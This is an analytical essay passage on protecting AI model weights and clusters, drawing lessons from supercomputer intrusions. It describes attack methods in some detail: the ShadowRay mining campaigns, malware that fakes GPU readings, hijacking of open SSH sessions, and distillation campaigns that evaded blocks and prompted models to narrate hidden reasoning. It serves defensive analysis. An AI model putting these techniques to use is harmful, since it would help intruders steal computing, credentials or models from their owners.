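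CSCS caught attempts to run a captcha cracker on its machines. Captchas are the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, and cracking them in bulk takes computing power. Whoever was behind the attempts wanted to use the center's hardware for their own purposes, as the Monero miners did in 2020.

Other risks come from what AI researchers download. Models often circulate in a Python file format called pickle, which can run code when opened. A researcher who loads a poisoned model may be running an attacker's program under her own account. In a dependency confusion attack, the attacker publishes a malicious software package under the same name as one a project expects to get from elsewhere, and the installer fetches the malicious one. Both attacks give an intruder access to the cluster without stealing a password or key. Researchers at an AI company could make the same mistakes,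 so this lesson from CSCS seems to apply to frontier AI clusters better than most.

Public training datasets are often lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses now lead to malware instead of the original images. Researchers who want fresh data may try to crawl the web themselves. CSCS forbids this on Alps, partly because websites and the networks that protect them might respond by blocking the whole center.

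CSCS enforces its rules by monitoring outbound traffic with a firewall and blocking suspicious sources while it investigates. It also recommends software registries that scan for known vulnerabilities. Much of the rest is persuasion through documentation, a Slack channel and weekly drop-in sessions. CSCS has to convince its users because they work for someone else, so it can't tell them which software to use as an employer could.

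This account comes from one center's own staff, who don't say how often each problem occurred. I still consider it decent evidence that AI users give attackers additional ways to get in, mainly through the software they download, while the old ways remain.

RIKEN's Rikyu, a smaller example, shared an authentication system with Fugaku, so its short user list did not protect it in the November breach. By the arithmetic above, a list that short should otherwise make a stolen login much less likely than at Fugaku.

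### Company weights at a government laboratory

Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, is a mixed case of the opposite kind, in which a company's model moved onto a public institution's machine. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or a related reasoning model on Venado. Researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories would share it.

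Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that Venado was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. The machine had moved to a classified network earlier that year. NNSA (2025), the US nuclear security agency that oversees the three laboratories, made the same announcement. Both said the model was running on Venado's own NVIDIA chips, so the weights had to be on the machine, and a Livermore scientist couldn't have used it there by sending questions to OpenAI's servers.

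Several institutions share Venado, as they would an open HPC center, but its users have to work on a classified network and undergo government vetting that is stricter than what most AI companies can do. The people using the same system as the model weights may therefore have been vetted more carefully on Venado than in the commercial data centers that hold other copies. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that AI companies get clearances or something similar for their own staff.

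The scientists who queried o3 didn't need access to its files. But Venado's administrators work for Los Alamos, not OpenAI, and some of them may have been able to access the weights, depending on how the two organizations set up the machine.

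## Who attacks each kind of cluster, and what do they want?

Someone who steals a Los Alamos administrator's login can open the same files as the administrator. How much an intruder will spend on getting in, what they do once inside, and how long they stay depend on what they want. Intruders have at least six reasons to break into a cluster, and past cases document some of them much better than others.

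| Motive | In the supercomputer record | On a frontier AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Established for one of the two European incidents in 2020 | Applies; miners already attack AI software |
| Credentials | Taken in 2004, in 2020 and at Fugaku, mostly to reach other sites | Applies, but the useful credentials differ |
| Research data | Only in the unverified Tianjin claim | Applies to code, datasets and customers' data |
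| Prestige | Possible in 2004, never established | Applies; a leaked model attracts a lot of attention |
| Model weights | No case among those above | Applies; probably the most valuable files there |
| Training methods | No case among those above | Applies, though a thief may not need the cluster |

Intruders usually steal credentials to get at something else. The Fugaku intruder collected keys that opened other institutions' machines, and an AI company's engineers have few of those. But AI infrastructure holds cloud credentials and API keys, which let a thief use models at someone else's expense. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks that exploited LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to AI models. The attacks it covers involved both credential theft and cryptocurrency mining. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues,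 2026) lists breaches from the last weeks of November 2026, including those at two software companies, Railway and OpenCode, that lost their users' API keys.

Academics eventually publish most of their results, so a thief who takes research data from a university often gains only a head start. This weakens the motive to steal it. Defense work is an exception, and so is most of what an AI company keeps on its cluster.

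Prestige is harder to document as a motive because intruders rarely explain why they acted. It would fit the 2004 leak of Cisco's source code, since code that anyone can read is hard to sell. The same reasoning applies to AI models, since someone who posts weights online gives up the chance to sell them. The owner still loses control of the model. RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and Mistral.

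### Miners on AI infrastructure

Attackers who want to mine cryptocurrency have already reached AI systems through Ray, open-source software that spreads AI workloads over many machines. Ray's job interface runs any code it receives without requiring a login, because its developers meant it for closed, trusted networks. Many users have connected it to the internet anyway, so anyone who finds their clusters can run programs on them.

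Security researchers call this weakness ShadowRay. The developers dispute that it is a flaw and have not patched it. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the first known campaign to between September 2023 and March 2024 and lists education among the sectors it hit. Oligo Security, which discovered the campaign, found that intruders had controlled some machines for at least seven months.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), by two of the company's researchers, describes a second campaign by different attackers. To find vulnerable servers, the attackers sent a harmless job to Ray servers across the internet. Each vulnerable server ran the job and contacted a machine the attackers were watching. The attackers then counted a cluster's processors and GPUs, claimed about 60 percent of them so that legitimate work kept running, and used Ray's scheduler to start their program on every node. Infected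 clusters then searched for more victims.

The attackers looked for NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. They hid the mining from Ray's dashboard, which showed 0 percent GPU use. Several groups competed for the same machines, and the attackers' scripts killed rival miners and blocked the services those miners reported to.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count includes decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed break-ins on only some of the servers. Their employer sells protection against this kind of attack, but they watched the attackers' code change from day to day and saw the miners running, so the campaign itself is well established.

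On some machines, the attackers could access model weights. One server was connected to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, several years of one company's work. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the attackers could have stolen such files, but the theft they document is of database credentials. The attackers may also have copied models without leaving traces, but it is at least as likely that they preferred mining, which paid regularly and didn't require a buyer.

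The victims included startups and research labs, but none of the accounts names a frontier AI company. This method would work against such a company only if the company left a job interface open to the internet. However, an intruder who got onto the internal network another way might find the same interface there, still requiring no login.

Miners have also become better at hiding their GPU use. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes an attack in late October 2026 that began with an exposed part of Ray. The intruders added their own SSH key, gained root access, and installed a modified version of NVIDIA's monitoring library. Standard tools then reported 0 percent GPU use, with false readings of 36 to 46°C for temperature and 100 to 200 watts for power draw.

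An administrator who trusted those readings would think the GPU was nearly idle. Seeing the real load requires a measurement independent of the compromised machine, such as an external power meter, which should still show the true consumption. A company training a large model could also notice the stolen computing through delays, because thousands of GPUs work in step and a few slow ones can hold up the rest.

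### RAND's five classes of attacker

A cryptocurrency miner working alone and an intelligence agency might use the same exposed interface, but only the agency would have the resources to keep trying for a year if that interface were closed. RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity, which combines the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
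|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
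| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The classes describe operations, so one group can appear in several. For example, a skilled criminal group making a low-priority attempt counts as OC2. Insiders share a class with criminal syndicates because RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment, though some of the measures differ.

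Attackers at the top of the scale have advantages besides money. OC4 attackers have state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 attackers also have expertise years ahead of anything public.

Each class has a matching security level. A system at SL1 can likely stop OC1 attacks, a system at SL2 can likely stop most OC2 attacks, and so on. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. RAND based the levels mainly on the judgment of 32 people it interviewed from AI companies, government and the security industry. They agreed much more about what weaker attackers can do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do.

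Placing the supercomputer intruders on this scale involves some guesswork, because an intruder's methods show only the minimum they were capable of. A state agency has no reason to use an advanced technique where a stolen password works.

| Case | Who did it | Rough class |
|---|---|---|
| TeraGrid and other sites, 2004 | One man charged over some intrusions; the rest unattributed | At least OC2 |
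| European mining incident, 2020 | Unattributed | OC2 or OC3 |
| European incident of unknown purpose, 2020 | Unattributed | At least OC2 |
| Tianjin, 2026 | Anonymous seller; theft unconfirmed | OC3 if the claim is true |
| Fugaku, 2026 | Unattributed | At least OC2 |

Given enough weeks, one capable person could have cracked the passwords and exploited the known flaws in 2004. The Fugaku intruder had to find a combination of settings the operators had missed, which takes skill but not necessarily a large budget. The Tianjin entry is higher because the seller described six months of coordinated copying from many hijacked machines.

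Among the confirmed intrusions, only the mining case suggests an upper limit on the attacker's spending, because a miner wants to make a profit. Someone who spends $10 million to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers will almost certainly lose money.

### What mining earns and what a model costs

We can roughly estimate the profit from mining. Lumelsky and Elbaz found hijacked clusters whose computing would cost about $4 million a year to rent. If an intruder used 60 percent of such a cluster, as in that campaign, and kept it for seven months, as on some machines in the earlier one, the stolen computing would cost $4 million × 0.6 × 7/12 = $1.4 million to rent.

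The miner's income must be lower than the rent. If mining earned more, people would rent machines and mine until the profit disappeared. Assuming that mining earns 5 percent of the rent, the miner's income is $70,000 over the seven months. The real share depends on the currency and its price.

Shorter thefts may earn very little. *64,000 Bitcoin Miners Redirected to OCEAN, but No Block Found* (Smith, 2026) reports that attackers redirected about 64,000 Bitcoin mining machines in November 2026. A miner earns new bitcoins by finding a block, the next batch of transactions in Bitcoin's ledger. The attackers found none, even with machines built for mining, which an intruder on a supercomputer would not have.

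The simplest estimate of the weights' value is the training cost that a thief avoids. The figure of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra dates from 2023, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year. A 2026 model therefore probably cost a good deal more, so $200 million is a cautious figure. It is still nearly 3,000 times the assumed mining income and over 140 times the full rental value of the stolen computing.

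A larger cluster narrows the gap, but not by enough to matter. At $3.50 an hour each, 10,000 A100s would cost $840,000 a day to rent. A miner who earned 5 percent of that would need about 13 years to make $200 million, and would have to use all 10,000 GPUs that whole time without anyone noticing.

Stealing weights saves the cost of training only for a government or company that would otherwise have trained a similar model. A criminal who sells them earns only what a buyer will pay, and the buyer has to trust that the files are genuine, have enough computing power to run them, and accept the risk of being caught with them. The Tianjin seller's asking price of hundreds of thousands of dollars is much closer to the mining income than to the cost of training a model. The comparison is therefore strong evidence of a motive for states and rival developers, but much weaker evidence of one for ordinary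 criminals.

RAND's budgets show which operations an attacker could justify financially. An income of $70,000 would pay for several OC2 operations but not a full OC3 one. If a model is worth $200 million to the thief, a $10 million OC4 operation breaks even with a 5 percent chance of success. A $1 billion OC5 operation would lose money even if success were certain, so a state would need a strategic reason or a more valuable model to attempt one.

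A weight thief also depends less than a miner on staying undetected. Each extra day a miner stays gives the operator another chance to find the program and end the income. If a company discovers a weight theft a week late, it can close the way in, but the thief still has the model.

### How quickly stolen weights lose value

A stolen model becomes less useful as better models appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. If training costs fall at the same rate, training an equally capable model *t* months later would cost the original amount × 2^(−t/8).

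A model that cost $200 million would cost $100 million to match after eight months, about $71 million after a year, $25 million after two years and $9 million after three. By this measure, the model's value would take almost three years to fall below the budget of an OC4 operation. The estimate leaves out changes in the price of chips and assumes the historical rate still holds.

A stolen model would lose its value much faster for some thieves. A company that wants to sell the best model on the market gains an advantage only until a competitor releases something better. If a developer publishes an equally good model for anyone to download, the stolen one has almost no commercial value. A stolen model may stay valuable longer for other purposes, such as finding flaws in software. It keeps that ability when a newer model appears, and a thief can run it without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

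A thief who wants to keep up with the leading AI company will need its next model too, and so has a reason to leave a hidden way back in after stealing the current model's weights. Such a thief is less different from a cryptocurrency miner, who needs continued access to keep mining.

### The methods behind the weights

Attackers can avoid this loss of value by stealing the training methods, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. These are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, including ways to design and train a model, improve it after the main training, and run it more efficiently.

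Stolen weights let a thief use one model immediately, while a thief who steals a training method can improve every model they train afterwards. The report gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who stole it before its publication would not have had a working model, but could have made any large language model they trained considerably more useful.

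To benefit from a stolen method, a thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers. This limits the number of interested attackers, though a thief without these resources could sell the method to a state or company that has them. Methods give an advantage for anywhere from weeks to years before somebody else discovers them.

They are also easier to steal. Participants in a RAND workshop pointed out that the central idea behind the transformer, the design underlying most large language models, is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The 20 experts gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which includes bribery, planted employees and staff who talk too much. They also thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit leaked passwords, bad configurations and former employees.

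RAND therefore defines a separate set of five levels for protecting methods, built on top of the levels for weights. The main difference is compartmentalization, dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the second level, this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and at the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive ones. Compartmentalization is difficult for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. A company may reasonably choose a higher level for its weights than for its methods.

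Intrusions into academic supercomputers are a poor guide to the theft of secret methods, because academic researchers usually publish their methods. Cluster logs also don't show when someone learns a secret through conversation.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also obtain some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends a more capable model many questions through its normal interface and trains a cheaper model on the answers. The weights never leave the owner's servers, but RAND included distillation in its 2024 list of attack methods because it can produce a partial imitation of the original model.

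In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale in a joint advisory. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the advisory's allegation that Moonshot AI used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the companies named in the advisory allegedly avoided detection by opening fraudulent accounts and sending requests through resellers that removed identifying information. When a provider blocked one route, their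 systems reportedly switched to another automatically. The companies also allegedly asked models to narrate the reasoning behind their answers, to recover steps that the provider keeps hidden.

These accusations come from a government with an interest in the outcome. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed them as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. But the American developers had already made similar complaints. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a single customer. Lawfare reports that in the same month Google cited an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries.

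The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and CyberScoop says Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it. The advisory is therefore evidence about what Chinese AI companies want, and only indirectly about what Chinese intelligence agencies plan.

There is a good case that distillation, as the cheaper route, makes weight theft less likely. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would cost less than $160,000 to run. Even at ten times that price, the copier would spend far less than the budget of an OC4 operation and would not have to break into anything. Distillation also avoids much of the loss of value that affects stolen weights, because the copier can query each new model when it comes out.

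But distillation gives the copier less than the weights would. According to a White House memo from April 2026, the resulting models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). They only appear to match American models, at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' summary of the memo (*U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The cost may also be understated, since the agencies say that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training a model leaves out the cost of data it obtained through distillation.

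Having the weights would also make distillation easier, because an attacker could ask the model unlimited questions on their own machines, with no accounts for the owner to block. Distillation is not a substitute for stealing an unreleased model, because outsiders can't query it through the company's interface.

Distillation probably reduces the incentive for these six companies to steal a model they can already query. It does much less to deter a state that wants an unreleased model, or one it can use in secret. The effort that went into evading blocks shows how strong the demand is. The agencies now recommend that AI companies detect suspected copiers and subtly alter the answers they receive. If such measures work, distillation will become slower and less reliable, and stealing the weights will look more attractive.

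## Which lessons about keys and passwords carry over?

Anyone who wants the weights themselves has to get into the machines that hold them. Intruders at research centers have mostly gotten in by logging in as somebody else. In *Our Current Threat Environment*, Nixon (2013) attributed 90 percent of the incidents in his research community to stolen or weak SSH credentials. Credential theft also causes the most common incidents at NERSC, a large US Department of Energy computing center, according to its *Cybersecurity Tutorial*.

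### Why one login opened so many sites

*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) describes how British researchers start on a university machine, move up to regional and national ones, and keep accounts on as many as they can. Davenport, who led the University of Bath's response to the 2020 attacks, believes the intruders reached Bath's 400-user cluster from other centers where its users also had accounts.

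Many users store private keys on the machines they use so that they can move data between them. Soon after the 2004 break-ins, Schechter, Jung and colleagues collected data on SSH files from 173 machines for *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting*. Of the 447 private keys they found, 276 (62 percent) had no passphrase. Of the 430 keys stolen at Fugaku in 2026, 54 percent had none. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, but habits seem to have changed little in twenty years.

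A center can't tell at login whether a user's key has a passphrase, because its server holds only the public half of the key. Asking users to be more careful doesn't help much when hundreds of keys are stored in one place. If only 2 percent of 430 keys lacked a passphrase, an intruder could still use about nine immediately. Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which had to shut down two clusters. They report in *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* that the intruders in 2020 used unprotected keys right away and may have cracked the passphrases on others.

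A thief also needs to know where a stolen key works. SSH's list of past connections helps, and many users also have a settings file that gives the username and key for each remote machine. Davenport calls the two files "the answer to a villain's prayer". Schechter and colleagues calculated that without such a list, a thief whose stolen credential worked on 1,000 distant accounts would need over two million random attempts on average to find one of them.

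Ordinary SSH keys don't expire. A copy of a private key left on an old server keeps working until somebody removes the matching public key from every account that accepts it. Intruders can also add a public key of their own to a victim's account. This leaves the victim's password unchanged, so alerts for password misuse don't go off, according to a USENIX article on a 2025 study of such planted keys.

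Trust between machines made stolen passwords more damaging. Singer's *Tempting Fate* describes the 2004 intrusion at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The intruder logged in with a password stolen at a partner site and got root on a workstation that staff had patched but not rebooted. From there, the intruder impersonated a user who had access to the machine that managed all the others, and that machine accepted the connection. The intruder then tried to run administrator commands on it but failed because those commands required a separate credential.

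Intrusions often spread between sites through scientific collaborations. In 2011 Nixon traced a break-in at the University of Oslo to the account of a user from a European astrophysics facility. He and the facility's staff eventually found compromised machines at three or four large astrophysics sites around the world.

### Multifactor login

Multifactor login requires a second proof of identity besides a password or key, usually a six-digit code from a phone app. The app and the center's server share a secret, and each combines it with the current time to calculate the same code, which changes every 30 seconds. A thief who recorded a password earlier can't produce the current code, so a login stolen at one center can no longer be used to log in to an account at another.

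Passwords alone are weak protection because users are easily tricked into revealing them. Ahmad (2023) reported that 2,000 users gave theirs away in a phishing exercise at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

After the San Diego intrusion, Singer gave administrators login tokens but thought they cost too much for several thousand ordinary users. By November 2018, a free phone app could replace the token, and Singer (2018), in *NERSC Multi-Factor Authentication*, told NERSC's users that all of them would need a second factor from the next allocation year.

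The centers hit in 2020 were slower to require two-factor login. When ARCHER reopened, it required a key with a passphrase plus a password, according to Duo's *Stolen Credentials Behind Supercomputing Attacks*. Malware on one laptop can capture the key, passphrase and password. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich required two-factor login on its Linux cluster only from July 2023 (LRZ's *Two-Factor Authentication on the Linux Cluster*). RWTH Aachen University, whose cluster had escaped the attacks, followed in January 2024 (RWTH Aachen IT Center's *Cluster security* (2024)).

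KIT moved faster and built its system in six weeks. Buchmüller's slides (2020) list the problems that followed, including users losing the only token they had registered. *What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure* reports that NERSC also found the harder problems were largely social.

The University of Florida's *Authentication With MFA* reports 99.7 percent fewer compromised accounts since the change to multi-factor authentication. That figure covers the whole university, including people who never use its supercomputer, and the page doesn't explain how staff counted compromised accounts. It is good evidence that a second factor protects against stolen passwords in general, but it doesn't show how many cluster intrusions the second factor prevented.

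#### Sessions that are already open

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found the main gap in one-time passwords early. It had moved about 1,000 users to them over three years when, in October 2010, someone compromised a cluster that required them. *Credential wars* (Krous and Sharma, 2011) traced the attack to a university machine from which a user had a long-running connection to the cluster.

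The intruder had root on the university machine and used a program of about 70 lines, published ten years earlier, to type commands into the user's open session. The user had already entered the one-time password, so the cluster treated the commands as the user's own. Krous and Sharma recommended session timeouts and faster patching, but admitted they had no good ideas for stopping this kind of attack.

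Convenience features can weaken login security. The University of Florida lets users open new connections through an existing one without another login prompt, and malware on the user's computer could probably do the same.

#### Programs that log in

A program can't answer a login prompt on a phone. According to the *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023), written for two particle physics experiments that submit work automatically, some centers compromise by letting the program log in with a key that works only from a short list of network addresses.

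At KIT, a researcher's SSH key works for one hour after a two-factor login and then locks again. A program's key is always unlocked, but an administrator has to approve it, it expires after a month, and it can be used to run only one command, from approved addresses. An intruder who copied such a key to another country would have little use for it, but one who took over a server at an approved address could still run the permitted command.

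### Certificates that expire

Some centers now accept a key only with a valid certificate. To get one, the user generates a key pair as before, then logs in to a central service with a second factor. The service signs the public key and returns the certificate, a file that names the user and an expiry time.

SSH keys at CSCS last one day by default (*Using SSH*), and CSC requires 24-hour certificates for Roihu, a Finnish supercomputer (*Setting up SSH keys*). NERSC also issues keys that expire after a day. But practice still varies within centers. LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, uses certificates for some projects and ordinary keys for others (LUMI's *SSH keys*).

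Making credentials expire quickly mostly hinders attackers who stockpile them. Krous and Sharma found that attackers relied on a store of valid credentials gathered elsewhere, and any one-day certificates in such a store would be useless by the next day. At Fugaku, RIKEN emailed users nearly 36 hours after blocking outside access. If the stolen keys had depended on one-day certificates, every certificate copied before the block would have expired before RIKEN sent the email.

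A short lifetime does not stop an intruder who uses a stolen credential immediately, as the 2020 intruders did with unprotected keys. A session can also outlast the certificate that opened it. Some designs add a further risk for convenience. CCAT's *Client setup*, from a telescope project's data center, leaves the private key unencrypted on the user's disk because the certificate lasts only 16 hours.

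### Hardware keys, revocation and scanning

A hardware key is a small device that the owner plugs in and usually has to touch. It stores the private half of a key pair, which malware can't copy. With WebAuthn, a common standard for web logins, the device's response is also tied to the real website's address, so a fake login page can't relay it the way it could relay a six-digit code. But malware on the laptop can still wait for the owner to log in and then use the session.

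Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer with 5,448 NVIDIA GPUs, requires its roughly 20 administrators to use hardware keys, while researchers log in through their universities (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024, *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*). A center can reasonably start by requiring hardware keys for administrators, since an administrator's login is worth far more to an intruder than a researcher's, and twenty devices are cheap.

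Revoking keys centrally shortens the cleanup. CSCS can cancel a key on all its systems at once. KIT no longer lets users keep lists of accepted keys in their home directories. Its login servers check keys against a central service instead, which also means that a key an intruder adds to the old list won't work.

Isambard-AI goes further with a "kill switch" that lets people outside the team cut a suspect's live connection, which deals with the Berkeley problem once someone notices it. Its logins also fail when a researcher's university account closes, so former students don't keep access for years. Revocation still depends on someone discovering the theft, and one center can't cancel keys at another. Everyone also depends on the central service. When it is down at CCAT, administrators can use a hardware key, but other staff can't log in.

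A center can scan its machines for secrets before an intruder does. Schechter and colleagues wrote a script for their survey that let an administrator check every account on a machine for private keys without passphrases. An intruder with root could run the same kind of search, so the center has to remove the secrets it finds.

A scan for SSH keys also misses much of what the 2020 intruders took. Buchmüller and colleagues list command histories, password-manager databases and settings files containing passwords.

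### Credentials inside an AI company

Rival AI companies don't share users as research centers do, but the other conditions behind the pattern of academic intrusions can exist within a single company, mainly for credentials used by software.

A training job needs permission to read data and write checkpoints. It usually gets this through a service account (an account for a program) or a cloud access token (a string of characters that grants access to whoever presents it). Developers sometimes leave credentials like these in code repositories. Build systems, which test code and prepare it for use, often hold credentials for many other systems. These credentials have the same weaknesses as a private key without a passphrase, because a program has to read them with no one present to enter a passphrase.

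Short-lived credentials help less when an intruder can request new ones. In CSCS's *Service Accounts*, a program presents a stored API key to get each certificate, which lasts one minute. Someone who steals the API key can request new certificates until the owner replaces the key. Cloud platforms can avoid the stored secret by giving a token to any program running on an approved machine, but an intruder who can run code on that machine also gets one.

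A 2023 case at Microsoft combined several of the academic mistakes. The company's AI researchers had published training data through a link containing a cloud access token, and the security firm Wiz found that the token gave access to the entire storage account. The account held 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers that contained private keys and passwords. The token allowed changes as well as reading, and would not have expired until 2051. Wiz is the only known finder, so the case shows how a theft could happen but not that one did.

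CircleCI, which runs a build system for other companies, did suffer a theft. According to its January 2023 incident report, malware on an engineer's laptop evaded the company's antivirus software and stole a session that had already passed two-factor login. The engineer could create access tokens for production systems, which let the intruder copy the keys and tokens that customers had stored with CircleCI. All its customers then had to replace their secrets, much as researchers had to after the 2020 attacks.

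In 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also reported unauthorized access to secrets users had stored for their applications, and it cancelled some access tokens. Even cryptocurrency miners collect cloud credentials. In 2020 CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, described TeamTNT, whose mining worm stole login details for Amazon's cloud.

The CircleCI breach is the closest match to the academic intrusions, because one person's stolen access led to credentials for many separate organizations. These organizations were connected by a shared supplier, rather than by shared researchers as the universities were. An AI company could lose secrets this way even if none of its employees had an account anywhere else.

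The sequence also works inside a company's own network, at least in simulation. In one test in *Hopper* (2021), a simulated attacker started from an engineer's laptop and, after three logins, reached a machine an administrator had recently used. The attacker then used the administrator's SSH credentials to enter the server that managed permissions and SSH keys. The study's detection system ranked this route among the month's ten most suspicious because people rarely made those connections. Finding such a route requires login records from every machine along it.

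### One stolen login at two kinds of site

Suppose malware copies everything in a researcher's SSH folder at 9:00 on a Monday, and the intruder first tries to use it on Wednesday.

| Step | Open center with ordinary keys | AI company with managed laptops and one-day certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | Malware copies a key with no passphrase | Malware copies the key and a certificate that expires by Tuesday, 9:00 |
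| Wednesday, first attempt | The key opens her account | The login fails, and a new certificate requires her hardware key and an approved laptop |
| Other sites | Her connection list names more centers, and the key opens her accounts there | Rival companies' clusters don't know her |
| Other credentials | With root, the intruder collects other users' keys | The intruder has none yet |
| Repair | Each center has to find and remove the key | Security staff cancel her access in one place |

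The company's advantage depends heavily on the two-day delay. An intruder who was watching on Monday could have waited for her to log in and then used her laptop, as the CircleCI and Berkeley intruders used sessions that were already open. Requiring an approved laptop would not stop this, because the intruder would be using one. The company's best chance would then be to notice the malware or the unusual commands, or to make her log in again soon, as Anthropic reportedly does every hour for privileged cloud accounts.

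On the cluster, the intruder would look for a service account's token. If the employee's training job can read only its own data, a stolen token gives access to one project. If every job runs under the same account, the token may give access to the checkpoints of every model in training, and it may still work from elsewhere after the company has replaced her laptop. So even if her login is very well protected, the damage depends on the service account's permissions.

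### Where the lesson weakens

A company can require its employees to use hardware keys and can block logins from laptops it didn't issue. KIT banned SSH keys after the attack, then worked to bring them back because the ban had cut off automated research. The share of academic break-ins that began with a stolen login is therefore probably too high a forecast for a company that enforces these rules on people, though it may be about right for one that leaves its service accounts unrestricted.

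The record also describes mostly attackers with modest capabilities. Nixon says the 2004 intruder's campaign compromised more than 1,000 sites over 18 months and led to the conviction of someone who was 16 at the time. His list of likely attackers ends with nation states, followed by a question mark.

A state can get in without a stolen password by bribing an employee or using an unknown software flaw. It can also steal the means of issuing credentials. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read US officials' email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. Any organization that issues certificates also has a signing key, and a thief who obtained it could log in as any user without that user's phone or hardware key.

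## Which lessons about separating networks carry over?

A thief who can log in as any user still has to reach the machine that holds the files. Which machines a login can reach depends on segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones so that access to one does not give access to the rest. Jungco reports in *Japan Shuts Down Fugaku Supercomputer After Cyberattack* (2026) that hackers entered Fugaku through a public dashboard and from there reached the network that staff use to run the machine.

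### NIST's four zones

In their 2024 guide for NIST, Guo and colleagues divide a supercomputer into four zones. Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks.

| Zone | What it contains | Who may log in | What may cross its boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, data transfer nodes, web portals | Users and administrators | Logins and files from outside; jobs and files going to other zones |
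| Management | Scheduler, configuration and log servers | Administrators | Job requests from users; settings and software for the other zones |
| Computing | Compute nodes | Administrators, and users on nodes the scheduler has assigned to them | Jobs from the scheduler; data to and from storage |
| Data storage | File servers and archives | Administrators | Requests to read and write files |

The management zone can't be completely closed to users, because the scheduler runs there and has to accept their jobs. Users send requests to the scheduler through a fixed set of commands and never log in to its server.

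Guo and colleagues recommend connecting the zones with several physical networks. A fast network joins the compute nodes to storage, a management network carries administrators' commands, and a user network may link the login nodes to the compute nodes. Each has its own private addresses. A researcher's program can then read terabytes of data without a route to the controllers that switch servers on and off.

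The rules on who may log in come from a companion document, SP 800-234, which is an "overlay", or set of adjustments to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), adapts 60 controls to supercomputers. The final version, announced in NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), came out on 4 May 2026 and also adapts 60. In its abstract, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) give safeguarding AI models as one reason to secure these machines. Some of the draft's detailed wording may have changed in the final version.

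Both versions build on NIST's "moderate" baseline, the middle of three levels, which is meant for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm. An AI company that expects a state to try to steal its weights would need more, and the overlay allows operators to add their own requirements.

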